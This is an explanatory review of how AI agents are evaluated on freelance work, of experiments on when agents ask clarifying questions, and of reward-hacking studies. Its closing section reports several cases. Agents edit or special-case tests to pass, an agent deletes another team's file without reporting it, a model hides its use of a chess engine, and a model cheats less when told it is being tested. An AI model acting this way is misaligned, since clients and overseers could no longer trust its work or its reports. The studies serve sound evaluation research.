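The rubric also omits the positions that the client listed in the job post, such as head of marketing or, in a very small company, chief executive. It asks only for "qualified" contacts and a column with their positions. Upwork told evaluators to apply the criteria exactly as written and not to interpret them, so a list of accountants might pass, even though the client presumably wanted people who could buy something.

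An email address may meet the criterion by having a valid format but belong to nobody, just as the baker's thank-you message may appear when no order has gone out.

Other published rubrics have stranger problems. One client wanted a medical blog post and promised to supply the topic and keywords later. The expert still made it an important criterion that the title be "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat", so a good post on another topic would fail. Another criterion requires the post to mention a particular doctor several times. The experts did not have access to the original freelancers' work, so these details may come from a sample among the client's attachments.

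In a translation job, the client gave the text's length as 1,500 words in the title and around 1,600 in the description, and the expert asked for 1,675. Five examples are too few to show how often this happens, but they are unlikely to be the worst because Upwork chose them for display.

These rubrics would be very unfair to an agent that had never seen them, and it is unclear whether the agents saw them in advance. In the procedure Yi and colleagues set out in code, the agent receives the rubric along with the job, but their description of the agent's inputs mentions only the job post, the attachments and any earlier submissions.

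How to interpret the scores depends on whether the agents had the rubric. If they did, the expert had already filled the gaps in the brief, and the index measures how well agents follow a detailed list. If they didn't, some failures came from requirements the agents could not have guessed, and the experts' feedback partly supplied details that nobody had asked about earlier. Yi and colleagues could settle this by publishing the exact instructions the agents received.

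### Tests, rubrics and human judgment

Automated tests are a third way to judge a deliverable. OpenAI's SWE-Lancer (2025) used them on software jobs from Upwork to ask whether AI models could earn $1 million from such work. Yi and colleagues describe it as one of the first tests of AI agents on jobs that clients had actually paid for. The two later indexes also cover work such as logos, floor plans and translations, which are difficult or impossible to check with a program, so both rely on human judges.

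Each method has a different way of overlooking a requirement. The table applies them to the faked order form on the baker's website.

| Method | Main advantage | When it would catch the faked form |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Quick, and the result is the same every time | If the programmer wrote a test that checks the inbox |
| Rubric | Shows which requirement the work failed | If the expert wrote a criterion about receiving orders |
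| Comparison with a professional's work | Can reveal faults that nobody listed | If an evaluator looks behind the page |

This job would be hard to evaluate under the Remote Labor Index, although the index's comparison looks like the most flexible of the three. Evaluators view deliverables in a web browser, and the researchers excluded categories such as back-end development (the parts of a website that visitors don't see) because the viewer cannot easily display them. They also asked evaluators to spend at most 20 minutes on a project. An evaluator with no inbox to check would see a thank-you message on both the professional's site and the agent's.

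Rubrics have a different weakness. Upwork told its experts to avoid subjective words such as "professional" and to focus on compliance with the contract rather than on quality beyond the stated criteria. This makes the scoring more predictable, but such a rubric can barely record poor quality, which was the most common problem in the Remote Labor Index. The agents' higher scores on Upwork's index may therefore reflect a more lenient standard as well as easier jobs. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that passing the rubric is not the same as acceptance by a client, and they did not measure how often two experts would give the same marks.

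All three methods can fail if an agent learns to pass the check without doing what the client wanted. Automated tests are the most obvious target because an agent may be able to read them, but work that only looks right can also mislead human judges.

#### Replacing the human judges

A holistic evaluation takes an average of 11.4 minutes, and each project has up to three evaluators, so testing one agent on all 240 projects can take up to 137 hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore built an AI judge, which opened both deliverables and decided whether a client would accept the agent's. The researchers adjusted the judge until its average score for four earlier systems matched the human evaluators'.

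The judge then greatly overrated newer models. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's work and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human evaluators had accepted 6.3% and 8.3%, respectively. It still ranked the systems in nearly the right order, which may be enough for a developer comparing two agents, but a client deciding whether to accept a particular floor plan needs an accurate judgment of that plan.

The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging this work requires the same skill with professional software that the agents lack. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to notice that it was crude. This explanation fits the example, but an equally simple one is that the judge was adjusted using work that was nearly all bad. It could match the human evaluators on those systems just by recognising obvious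 failures, then struggle with work that was almost good enough.

The same problem could affect the human evaluators. The 94.4% agreement was measured when most deliverables had glaring errors, and Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the work improved. Now that the best agent succeeds on about two projects in five, two evaluators who each passed that share of its projects at random would agree only about half the time. A new agreement figure would therefore be much more informative than the old one.

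### The jobs that went wrong are missing

Both indexes leave out the jobs that would be most useful for studying disputes. They favor jobs that had complete instructions and that a freelancer had already finished successfully. The Remote Labor Index also excludes jobs that require interaction with the client. A brief so vague that the freelancer gave up or the client refused to pay had little chance of getting into either index.

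Testing agents only on jobs that freelancers completed successfully probably overstates how well the agents would do on all freelance jobs. It also exaggerates the gap between agents and people, because the freelancers' success rate on these jobs is 100% by design.

An invented example shows how both can happen at once. Suppose clients post 80 clear jobs and 20 vague ones. Freelancers succeed at 72 of the clear jobs and 14 of the vague ones, so 14% of all the jobs fail, as on vWorker. An agent would succeed at 40% of the clear jobs and 20% of the vague ones. The researchers test the agent only on the 72 clear jobs that freelancers completed, and it again succeeds at 40%.

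| | All 100 jobs | The 72 selected jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers' success rate | 86% | 100% |
| Agent's success rate | 36% | 40% |
| Gap | 50 points | 60 points |

Selection raises the agent's score by 4 points and the freelancers' by 14. If half of all jobs were vague, the agent would succeed on only 30% of all jobs but still score 40% on the selected ones. If agents also tend to fail the jobs that freelancers fail, selection would raise the agent's score by more than it does in this example.

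The size of the bias is unknown because nobody has measured the figures needed to calculate it, especially how much worse agents do on vague jobs than on clear ones. Its direction seems fairly certain, since it would reverse only if agents handled vague or disputed jobs better than clear ones. That could happen with jobs where the first freelancer failed for personal reasons, such as illness or a quarrel with the client, but such jobs are unlikely to offset the effect of the vague ones.

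#### Biases against the agents

Other features of the Remote Labor Index lower the agents' scores. The researchers left out content writing because agents could already do many of those jobs, and they favoured work whose results an evaluator can see or hear. Brand and Burnham note that, as a result, a large share of the projects are multimedia work, which AI models do relatively poorly. A random sample of Upwork jobs would contain more work that agents do well.

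Evaluators also know which deliverable is the agent's, and their training covers common faults in AI work. This helps them find real errors, but it may make them stricter with the agent than with the professional. If the brief allows several good results, they may also start to treat the professional's version as the correct one. For example, the baker's brief might leave the colours open, and the professional might choose pastels. An agent that chose black and gold would have broken no instruction, but an evaluator who had just looked at the pastel site might still think the agent's colours were wrong.

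A second professional would face the same disadvantage. Researchers could measure it by hiring another freelancer for each project, providing the same brief with no chance to ask questions, and mixing that person's work with the agents' before evaluation. If evaluators accepted only 80% of the second freelancers' deliverables, 80% would be a more realistic human standard than 100%. This would be expensive, since the original projects cost more than $140,000 in total, but even a sample of 50 cheaper projects would help.

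#### Work with less tidy instructions

In their review for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham point out that agents in these tests get a single fixed instruction and hand in a single set of results, while people usually work out the goals and requirements with a client over several exchanges. Brand and Burnham consider the tidy instructions fairly realistic for freelancing, where the person hired is a stranger with little background to draw on. They think high scores would still show only that agents can carry out isolated tasks, and that people would then spend more of their time planning the work and checking the results.

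In a more recent test at the same organisation, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for its own employees. This doesn't contradict Fable 5.2's 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, because the tasks and the standard are different. But it is a reason not to read that score as the share of ordinary office work that an agent could take over.

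Upwork could use its own records to measure the effect of difficult briefs. It could look for jobs that ended in a refund or dispute, after which the client hired a second freelancer and was satisfied. The second freelancer's deliverable would show what the client had wanted. Agents could then attempt these jobs from the original brief, along with jobs of similar price and type that had succeeded the first time. Much lower scores on the jobs that had first failed would suggest that the same jobs are hard for people and agents. To find out whether the brief caused the failures, the experts would also have to read the old messages and check which requirements the client had added after the first freelancer failed.

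## Experiments on when AI agents ask for missing information

The two indexes of freelance jobs can't show whether an agent asks good questions, because the Remote Labor Index forbids questions and Upwork's index leaves out jobs that need many of them. Other researchers have tested this more directly by removing information from a task with complete instructions and watching what the agent does. In most of these experiments, the agent can question a simulated client, another language model that has the complete instructions.

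### An early test on software faults

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used 500 reports of faults in public software projects, each with automated tests to check the repair. A language model shortened the reports, dropping details such as error messages. Six models then tried to fix the faults given the full report, the short one, or the short one and a simulated user they could question. The simulated user answered only from the full report and otherwise replied that it didn't have the information.

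All six models fixed significantly more faults when their instructions required them to ask questions than when they had only the short report. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, reaching 89% of the score it got with full reports. Without encouragement, the models almost never asked questions.

The researchers also made questions optional and mixed full reports with short ones to see whether the models could tell which reports needed a question.

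| Model and instructions | Asked about a full report | Failed to ask about a short one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that asking is critical | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, under any instructions | 0% | 100% |

These models are now far behind the best ones, but the table still shows why the number of questions a model asks is a poor measure of how well it recognizes missing information. Llama asked about nearly every short report because it asked about nearly everything. The short reports also obviously lacked detail, whereas the baker's brief for the $300 website looks complete.

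### LHAW and its test runs

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, applied the same idea to longer tasks: office work in a simulated company, code repairs, and jobs that require several online tools. They removed four kinds of information:

- the goal, such as what the finished summary should contain
- constraints, such as a budget or a cut-off date
- inputs, such as which file to use
- context, such as who "the team" is

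A language model first marks the passages that could be removed. It gives each passage two scores from 0 to 1, one for how critical it is and one for how easily an agent could guess it. The passage's priority for removal is criticality × (1 − guessability).

Deleting a passage from a task can create a different task with nothing missing. For example, if a request for all users aged 18 to 34 loses the ages, it becomes a clear request for all users. Pu and colleagues therefore ran agents several times on each variant and discarded the variants that had become new tasks. They labelled the rest "outcome-critical" if the agents always failed, "divergent" if the results varied, and "benign" if the agents always succeeded. The final set has 285 variants.

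The table gives the results for the 100 variants that involve online tools. A model succeeds if at least one of three attempts does.

| Model | Full instructions | Gap, no questions allowed | Gap, questions allowed | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
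| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The fall from 100% to below 50% is largely a result of how Pu and colleagues selected the tasks. They kept only tasks that three of these models could do with full instructions, and agents had always failed on half of the variants. The fall therefore doesn't measure how much a typical gap lowers performance. The recovery is more informative, because the agents still had to notice the gap, ask about it and use the answer.

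Pu and colleagues also varied what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When told the user was a "busy executive" to interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, the model asked 124 questions in 300 attempts, and its average score for partial progress rose by 16.7 points. With the normal instructions, it asked 186 and gained 23.3 points. When told the user was a supervisor waiting to help, it asked 266 and gained 25.6. The first 62 extra questions added 6.6 points and the next 80 added only 2.3, which suggests that when the model asks fewer questions, it favors the more important ones to some extent.

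### AM-Bench and the rules nobody mentioned

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 48 tasks. Each task has a complete version and six variants, in which the goal, the context (which includes the input files) or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. GPT-5.6 Sol drafted the variants and the researchers reviewed them, but they did no test runs like LHAW's. The models tested were GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Flash, and GLM-5.3. Each worked in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its input, for a total of 20,160 runs.

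An agent succeeds if it finishes the original task without breaking any of the original rules. With complete instructions, 76.5% of runs succeeded.

| Problem with the instructions | Succeeded | Finished but broke a rule | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous goal | 25.0% | 0.9% | 13.2% |
| Missing goal | 12.5% | 1.3% | 31.8% |
| Ambiguous context | 27.8% | 2.6% | 11.7% |
| Missing context | 19.4% | 1.6% | 15.6% |
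| Ambiguous constraints | 33.7% | 38.6% | 5.8% |
| Missing constraints | 0.0% | 77.5% | 4.9% |

Neither LHAW's nor AM-Bench's main results include a rate of wrong guesses. For constraints, the closest figure is the share of runs that finished but broke a rule. For goals, Huang and colleagues did a closer analysis of GLM-5.3 in one harness. When the goal was ambiguous, 73% of its runs used a tool meant for some other goal, compared with 5% under complete instructions. But 17 of those 59 runs still finished the intended task, so 73% overestimates the rate of wrong guesses.

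The 0% success rate with missing constraints is also misleading. In one task, an agent has to find meeting times, and the complete version forbids it to open certain private files. The version with missing constraints drops the ban and tells the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The tool descriptions no longer mention that the files are private. An agent that opens them is following its instructions, so this variant shows how rarely agents ask about a rule when nothing hints that one exists, not whether they would respect an obvious but unstated limit.

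Some of the goal variants are unfair in a similar way. One task asks for the number of lines in a file. Its ambiguous version asks for "a suitable summary", but the evaluator still accepts only the number. The sensible response is to ask, but agents never got a reply to their questions in AM-Bench. Huang and colleagues estimated how much answers would help by replacing the result of each run that contained a question with the same agent's average result under complete instructions. Success would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing, because so few agents asked. Even these estimates are optimistic, since they assume that every question gets a complete answer.

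The harness had a large effect on how often a model asked for missing information. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of runs in the NullClaw harness and 3.0% in the OpenClaw harness. A client therefore can't tell from the model alone whether an agent will ask.

Agents asked more often about a missing goal than about an ambiguous one. Pu and colleagues noticed a similar pattern. When they replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file", agents often made a confident wrong assumption. Deleting the detail entirely could make the gap easier to notice. The baker's menu, with an old address at the top and the right one at the bottom, has the more dangerous kind of gap because it seems to contain the answer.

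### Answers that come too late

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) took 84 of LHAW's variants and supplied the missing information at fixed points, without waiting for the agent to ask. The results for the tasks with online tools were as follows.

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
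| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs stays useful until about halfway. That seems to overstate the result, since 36% is hardly better than 33%, and each kind of information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model. A safer conclusion is that an answer helped much more in the first tenth of the work than later.

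In a separate test of 300 sessions, models could ask questions at any point. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If the timing results apply to these tasks, most of the questions came too late to help much.

### Which missing facts matter, and who can supply them?

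In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) returned to software faults to find out which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They identified six kinds in 112 badly incomplete reports, then had GPT-5 rewrite complete reports without some of that information. Across 700 rewrites, a coding agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%.

The researchers then trained a statistical model to predict success from the kinds of information present, and calculated a Shapley value for each kind. This measure from game theory is the average change in the prediction when one kind of information is added to each possible combination of the others.

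| Kind of information | Share of the total effect |
|---|---|
| Error information, such as the message shown in a crash | 34.0% |
| How to carry out the repair | 18.4% |
| Software version and settings | 16.3% |
| Steps that reproduce the fault | 14.3% |
| What the program should do instead | 10.5% |
| Outside documents | 6.5% |

The ranking is tentative because the margins of error overlap. The paper also says that people most often leave out less important facts. It reports that expected behaviour is missing from 65% of reports and error information from 33%, but its table reverses these figures. If the table is right, people most often leave out error information, which is the most important fact.

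This ranking wouldn't apply to the baker's website, since a new site has no error message to report. The findings on what makes a question answerable transfer more easily. The researchers called a question answerable if the complete report contained the answer and the shortened one did not. Answerable questions tended to be about something the user could see, copy or do, such as a version number or the output of a command. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's inner workings. The baker could answer "Which inbox do you check every morning?" but probably not "Which mail protocol should the form use?"

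#### Training a model to ask

The obvious way to train a model to ask good questions is to reward it when the agent then fixes the fault. That would take a whole repair attempt for every set of questions, so Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig scored the questions themselves:

reward = ¼ × (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions whose answer isn't already in the report. Diversity is the share that don't resemble the model's other questions, including those it asks about other reports. Answerability is the share the user can answer, and relevance reflects the weights in the table above. The score applies these checks in order, and a set of questions that fails one earns nothing for it or for later ones. Otherwise the model could earn points for answerability by asking for facts the user had already given.

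The researchers trained a small model on 3,000 examples, and then on another 1,000 reports with this reward. They tested it on 250 reports.

| Questions from | Faults fixed | Questions per report |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| The trained model | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| The trained model, without the answerability reward | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| Nobody, but with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 |

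The trained model led GPT-5 by only three reports out of 250, so the useful result is that it needed about two fewer questions. Dropping the answerability reward removed nearly all of the benefit. Even with that reward, only about 37% of the questions were answerable, or roughly one per report.

### How much a question reveals

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a question for reducing the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants. The ideal measure is the expected information gain:

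I(G; A | Q, x) = E[H(G | x) − H(G | x, Q, A)]

G is the user's goal, x is what the agent knows so far, Q is the question and A is the answer. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is zero when the goal is certain and one bit when two goals are equally likely. E is the average over the possible answers. The gain from a question is the agent's current uncertainty minus its expected uncertainty after the answer. Asking which of the two addresses on the menu to use gains one bit if they seem equally likely, and 0.81 bits if the agent is 75% sure of the top one.

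Calculating this for every possible goal and answer is impractical. During training, however, the researchers know the true goal, *G\**, and can use a simpler reward:

R = (1/L) × [log P(G\* | x, Q, A) − log P(G\* | x)]

P is the probability the model gives the text of the true goal, and L is the length of that text. The reward is positive if the exchange raises P. Asking nothing earns zero, and a distracting question can earn a negative reward. The simulated user revealed details only in reply to specific questions, so that the model couldn't earn the reward by asking for more details every time.

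Deng and colleagues tested the trained model as an assistant to five agents on simulated customer service tasks. The model raised the agents' average success rate from 23.6% to 27.3% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In another test, success rose with the number of questions allowed, then levelled off or fell.

Information gain doesn't measure how much harm a wrong guess would do. Suppose the agent is 75% sure of the email address but has no idea whether the baker would prefer pastels or black and gold. Asking about colours gains more information (1 bit, against 0.81 for the address), but the baker will see the wrong colours at once, whereas a wrong address could lose the baker orders for weeks.

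### A rule for asking

In *Value of Information* (2026), the agent compares the expected benefit of each question with its cost. It asks the one with the largest net benefit, and gets on with the work when no question is worth its cost. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) tests a similar method, which got better results with fewer questions than choosing questions by information gain.

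A simple version needs only three numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, *R* the cost of redoing the work after a wrong guess, and *c* the cost of the question. Guessing costs *p* × *R* on average, and a question that settles the matter costs *c*. The agent should therefore ask if

*p* × *R* > *c*

Suppose the baker's $300 job takes a freelancer ten hours, or $30 an hour, and the baker's time is worth the same. If fixing a wrong address takes two hours, *R* is $60. A question that takes each of them five minutes costs $5, so the freelancer should ask if the chance of a wrong guess is above 8.3% (5/60). With the one-in-four chance assumed earlier, guessing costs $15 on average.

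Now suppose an agent can make the same repair for $0.10 in computing, plus two minutes of the baker's time to point out the mistake. *R* falls to $1.10. A question still takes five minutes of the baker's time, or $2.50, so the agent should guess even if it is almost certain to be wrong.

Asking helps less when the client might not know the answer. If the baker can settle the question only half the time, the freelancer's average saving falls from $15 to $7.50, which is still more than $5.

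#### When redoing the work isn't cheap

The agent's figure of $1.10 applies only if the baker notices the mistake immediately. A wrong address that goes unnoticed might lose $200 worth of cake orders. The expected cost of a wrong guess is then $1.10 + $200 × *u*, where *u* is the chance that the mistake goes unnoticed.

| Who builds the site | Cost of a wrong guess | Average cost of guessing | Cost of asking |
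|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancer, and the baker notices | $60 | $15 | $5 |
| Agent, and the baker notices | $1.10 | $0.28 | $2.50 |
| Agent, and the baker has an even chance of not noticing | $101.10 | $25.28 | $2.50 |

With these figures, the agent should ask when the chance of an unnoticed mistake exceeds about 4.5%. For fast agents, the decision therefore depends more on how easily the client would spot a mistake than on how long the repair takes.

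Some actions can't be redone. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "handle" a request, which the agent takes as permission to pay overdue tickets automatically. The paper proposes a separate check before each action for evidence, in the user's request, the tool descriptions or the earlier steps, that the agent has chosen the right tool and details and that no other reading is plausible. Compared with asking a language model to judge the action, this check cut the error rate on unwanted actions from 44.3% to 2.1% in one set of tests and from 32.4% to 18.7% in another.

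The hardest number to estimate is *p*. The freelancer who misread the menu would have put it at zero. Agents that asked about missing constraints in fewer than 5% of runs probably underestimated it too. The rule only helps an agent decide whether to ask about a gap it has already noticed.

### Do questions help freelancers?

Labour-market data could in principle show whether freelancers who ask more questions end up with fewer failed jobs. The study with the most messages, *A Little Too Personal*, doesn't measure this. Its messages come from early 2010, and its four main measures concern only wording and timing:

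- how closely a freelancer's first message resembles the one for their previous project
- how many words a bid shares with the job description
- how regular the freelancer's messaging hours are
- how quickly the freelancer replies

None of these distinguishes a question about the work from a greeting or a sales pitch. Freelancers who reused their opening message were less likely to win the job, and those whose bids echoed the job description were more likely to win it. A freelancer can echo the description without understanding it, so neither result is evidence about clarification.

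The researchers also note that freelancers who sent progress updates were more likely to finish and get paid. This is the closest the study comes to evidence for showing work early, but it is an informal observation, and freelancers whose work is going well also have more progress to report.

Messages between clients and freelancers must contain many clarification questions, both before hiring and during the work. A researcher with access could label these questions and compare the outcomes. But a simple comparison could make questions look harmful, because vague jobs lead to more questions and probably also to more failures. A better test would be to prompt a random half of freelancers to ask one question before starting, then compare refunds and disputes between the two groups. No marketplace seems to have published such a test.

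### The case against asking

Every question takes some of the client's attention. Pu and colleagues list three drawbacks of asking: the interruption, the delay while the agent waits, and a loss of trust if it asks too much. The delay matters less if the agent can work on something else. But *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) points out that several tasks may share one person's attention, so a question about one uses time that another might need. If ten agents each ask the baker one five-minute question, the baker spends 50 minutes answering.

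An agent can avoid some questions by looking for the answer first. In *Ambig-SWE*, the two Claude Sonnet models explored the code before asking anything, and got about as much information from the user as models that asked more questions. On the baker's job, a recent invoice might show which address the bakery uses. An agent might also find the address in notes from earlier work for the same client.

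The experiments make asking questions look more useful than it is with real clients, because a simulated client replies at once and has the complete instructions. A real client may give a hasty or wrong answer, or may not have decided yet. The experiments also remove facts that somebody had already written down, whereas the baker left out email delivery because it seemed too obvious to mention. An agent might guess such a requirement more easily than an arbitrary detail deleted by a researcher, but it might also never think to ask about it.

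A question can also shift blame to the client. Suppose the freelancer asks, "Shall I store orders in the control panel?" and the baker says yes without knowing what that implies. If no emails arrive, the freelancer can show the reply to a mediator, even though the question didn't help the baker get any orders. An agent that learned to avoid blame could do the same by sending a long list of technical questions and treating every "yes" as approval. A question like "How will you find out that someone has ordered a cake?" would be much harder to misuse.

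### Stating assumptions and showing a sample

An agent can also make a guess and tell the client about it: "Orders will go to the address at the top of your menu. Tell me if you use a different one." The baker can correct this in a few seconds, and the agent doesn't have to wait. LHAW came close to this in its instructions for the busy executive, which told the agent to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. But they didn't tell it to report them, so the experiment doesn't show how much reporting would help.

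In the baker's job, for example, if a clear note cut the chance of an unnoticed mistake from 50% to 5%, the average cost of guessing would fall from $25.28 to about $2.80, close to the $2.50 cost of a question. This works only if the baker reads the note. The baker probably wouldn't read a list of forty assumptions, so an agent should state the few that would be most expensive to get wrong.

Showing an early sample can also expose gaps the agent never noticed. Before building the other pages, the agent could finish the order form, submit a test order for a birthday cake and ask the baker whether it arrived. If this takes the baker two minutes and catches every wrong address, it costs about $1.28 on average, including repairs. It would also catch a badly configured mail service or a form that stores orders in the control panel, even if the agent never thought to ask about either. The sample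 has to be the working form, because a picture of the thank-you page wouldn't show the baker where the orders go.

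## AI agents that pass the check without doing the work

A test order for a birthday cake would expose most faults in the baker's order form. But an agent that knew about the test could build a form that sends the baker that one order and discards every other. On an ordinary job, specification gaming like this is hard to tell from an honest mistake, so nobody can count it reliably. Researchers who study it in AI agents, where it is usually called "reward hacking", therefore build tasks in which a shortcut leaves clear evidence.

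### Tests that contradict the instructions

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) took programming tasks from two existing collections and changed the automated tests to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might ask for a program that recognises prime numbers, while a test might pass only programs that reject 7. An agent should follow the instructions and fail the test. It can pass only by breaking the instructions, so its cheating rate is the share of tasks it passes.

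The researchers made two versions of each task. In the "one-off" version, they changed the expected answer in a single test. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected answer, so a program can pass both only by cheating. Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. The researchers instructed the agents to leave the tests alone, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

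On SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to large software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time in the one-off version and 54% in the conflicting version. The second figure is better evidence of gaming. An agent that finds one odd test might honestly conclude that the test shows what the project's owners want and that the instructions are out of date. In the conflicting version, two tests contradict each other, so no program can pass both without cheating. Two other models from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, cheated on about half of the conflicting repairs.

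The other collection has short, self-contained problems, and GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9% of the one-off versions. Some agents edited the tests despite the ban. Others left the tests alone and wrote code that detected a test and returned the answer needed to pass it.

### What Gray Swan counts as cheating

More recent figures come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports some of the scores in the table below.

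| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

According to Faisal, an agent cheats in this test if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

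This category is wider than specification gaming. The deletion freed up space, so it satisfied the wording of the task. But an agent could delete the file because it knew nobody would check, or because it never looked at who was using it. A freelancer who did the second would be careless rather than dishonest, so the scores probably include some recklessness along with deliberate cheating.

The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the best models is uncertain, though the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private tests to AI developers.

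A low score might also reflect an agent that behaves better when it recognises a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Fable 5.2 often cheated and added one line to tell the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Cheating fell from 34% of runs to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating fell from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, Gray Swan's scores could make newer models look more honest than they are on real jobs.

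Cheating rates also depend heavily on the task. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one benchmark. These percentages don't estimate how often an agent would cheat the baker.

### Code that passes its tests but isn't fit to use

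An agent can also pass a check honestly and still deliver work that the client would reject. METR (2026) measured how often this happens by asking four maintainers, the people who decide what code goes into a public software project, to review repairs from SWE-bench. Five AI models from 2024 and 2025 had written 296 of the repairs, 265 of which had passed the automated tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each repair.

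Maintainers can be inconsistent, so METR also had them review 47 human-written repairs that the projects had already adopted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. Even after this correction, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests.

An earlier METR study compared test results with human reviews on 18 much larger tasks, but it used only one model, and METR's own staff did the reviewing. The newer study is more reliable because its reviewers were the people whose approval a programmer would need.

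The maintainers gave a main reason for most rejections. Some repairs were wordy or ignored the project's conventions, a group that would presumably include missing documentation. Others broke code elsewhere in the program or did not fix the fault. METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write any. According to the news site The Decoder, many of the rejections were for functional errors rather than style.

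METR had no category for gaming, but gaming probably explains few of the rejections. SWE-bench normally hides its tests from the agent, so the agent can't easily write code that satisfies only those tests. Zhong and colleagues had to expose the tests to study cheating. Ordinary mistakes and omissions therefore seem enough to make about half of the passing work unacceptable.

This is an upper estimate of the problem for a client who can send work back, because the agents had only one attempt. A programmer would usually revise a repair after the maintainer's comments. METR also thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and newer models may do better.

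### Does a vague brief cause gaming?

If agents cheat mainly because their instructions leave room for it, clients could prevent most cheating by writing fuller briefs. *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined* (Hoang, 2026) reports a small experiment that supports this view. GPT-6 Astra had to play chess against a strong program, and only a win counted. The instructions said that the game would evaluate "your ability". Astra used a chess program to choose its moves in all 20 games and never mentioned this in its final report.

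Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them among its abilities. When Hoang replaced "your ability" with "your own reasoning", Astra used the chess program in only 1 of 10 games and lost the other 9. The original wording resembles client briefs that didn't mention AI, which many freelancers took as permission to use it.

Hoang tried 41 versions of the instructions. In a reply to Hoang's post, Brendan Long objects that a client needs to know in advance which wording will work. The experiment also doesn't show that Astra had misunderstood the original rule, because a clearer rule might just be harder to ignore. To test this, one could show the original instructions to another copy of Astra, with no game to win, and ask whether they allow a chess program. If it usually answered no, misunderstanding would be a poor explanation.

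Zhong and colleagues also found that wording strongly affected cheating on short problems. GPT-5 cheated on as many as 92% of the conflicting versions under loose instructions, but on only 1% under strict ones, which told it to stop if a test was wrong and not to work around the test. For o3, the rate fell from over 85% to 33%. The loosest instructions were impossible to obey fully because they demanded both a correct program and a pass on every test. But both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when the researchers dropped the demand to pass every test.

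Strict instructions reduced cheating much less on repairs to large projects, which are more like real jobs. GPT-5's cheating rate fell only from 66% to 54%, and Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. The agents had clear orders to stop, so vague instructions can't explain the cheating that remained.

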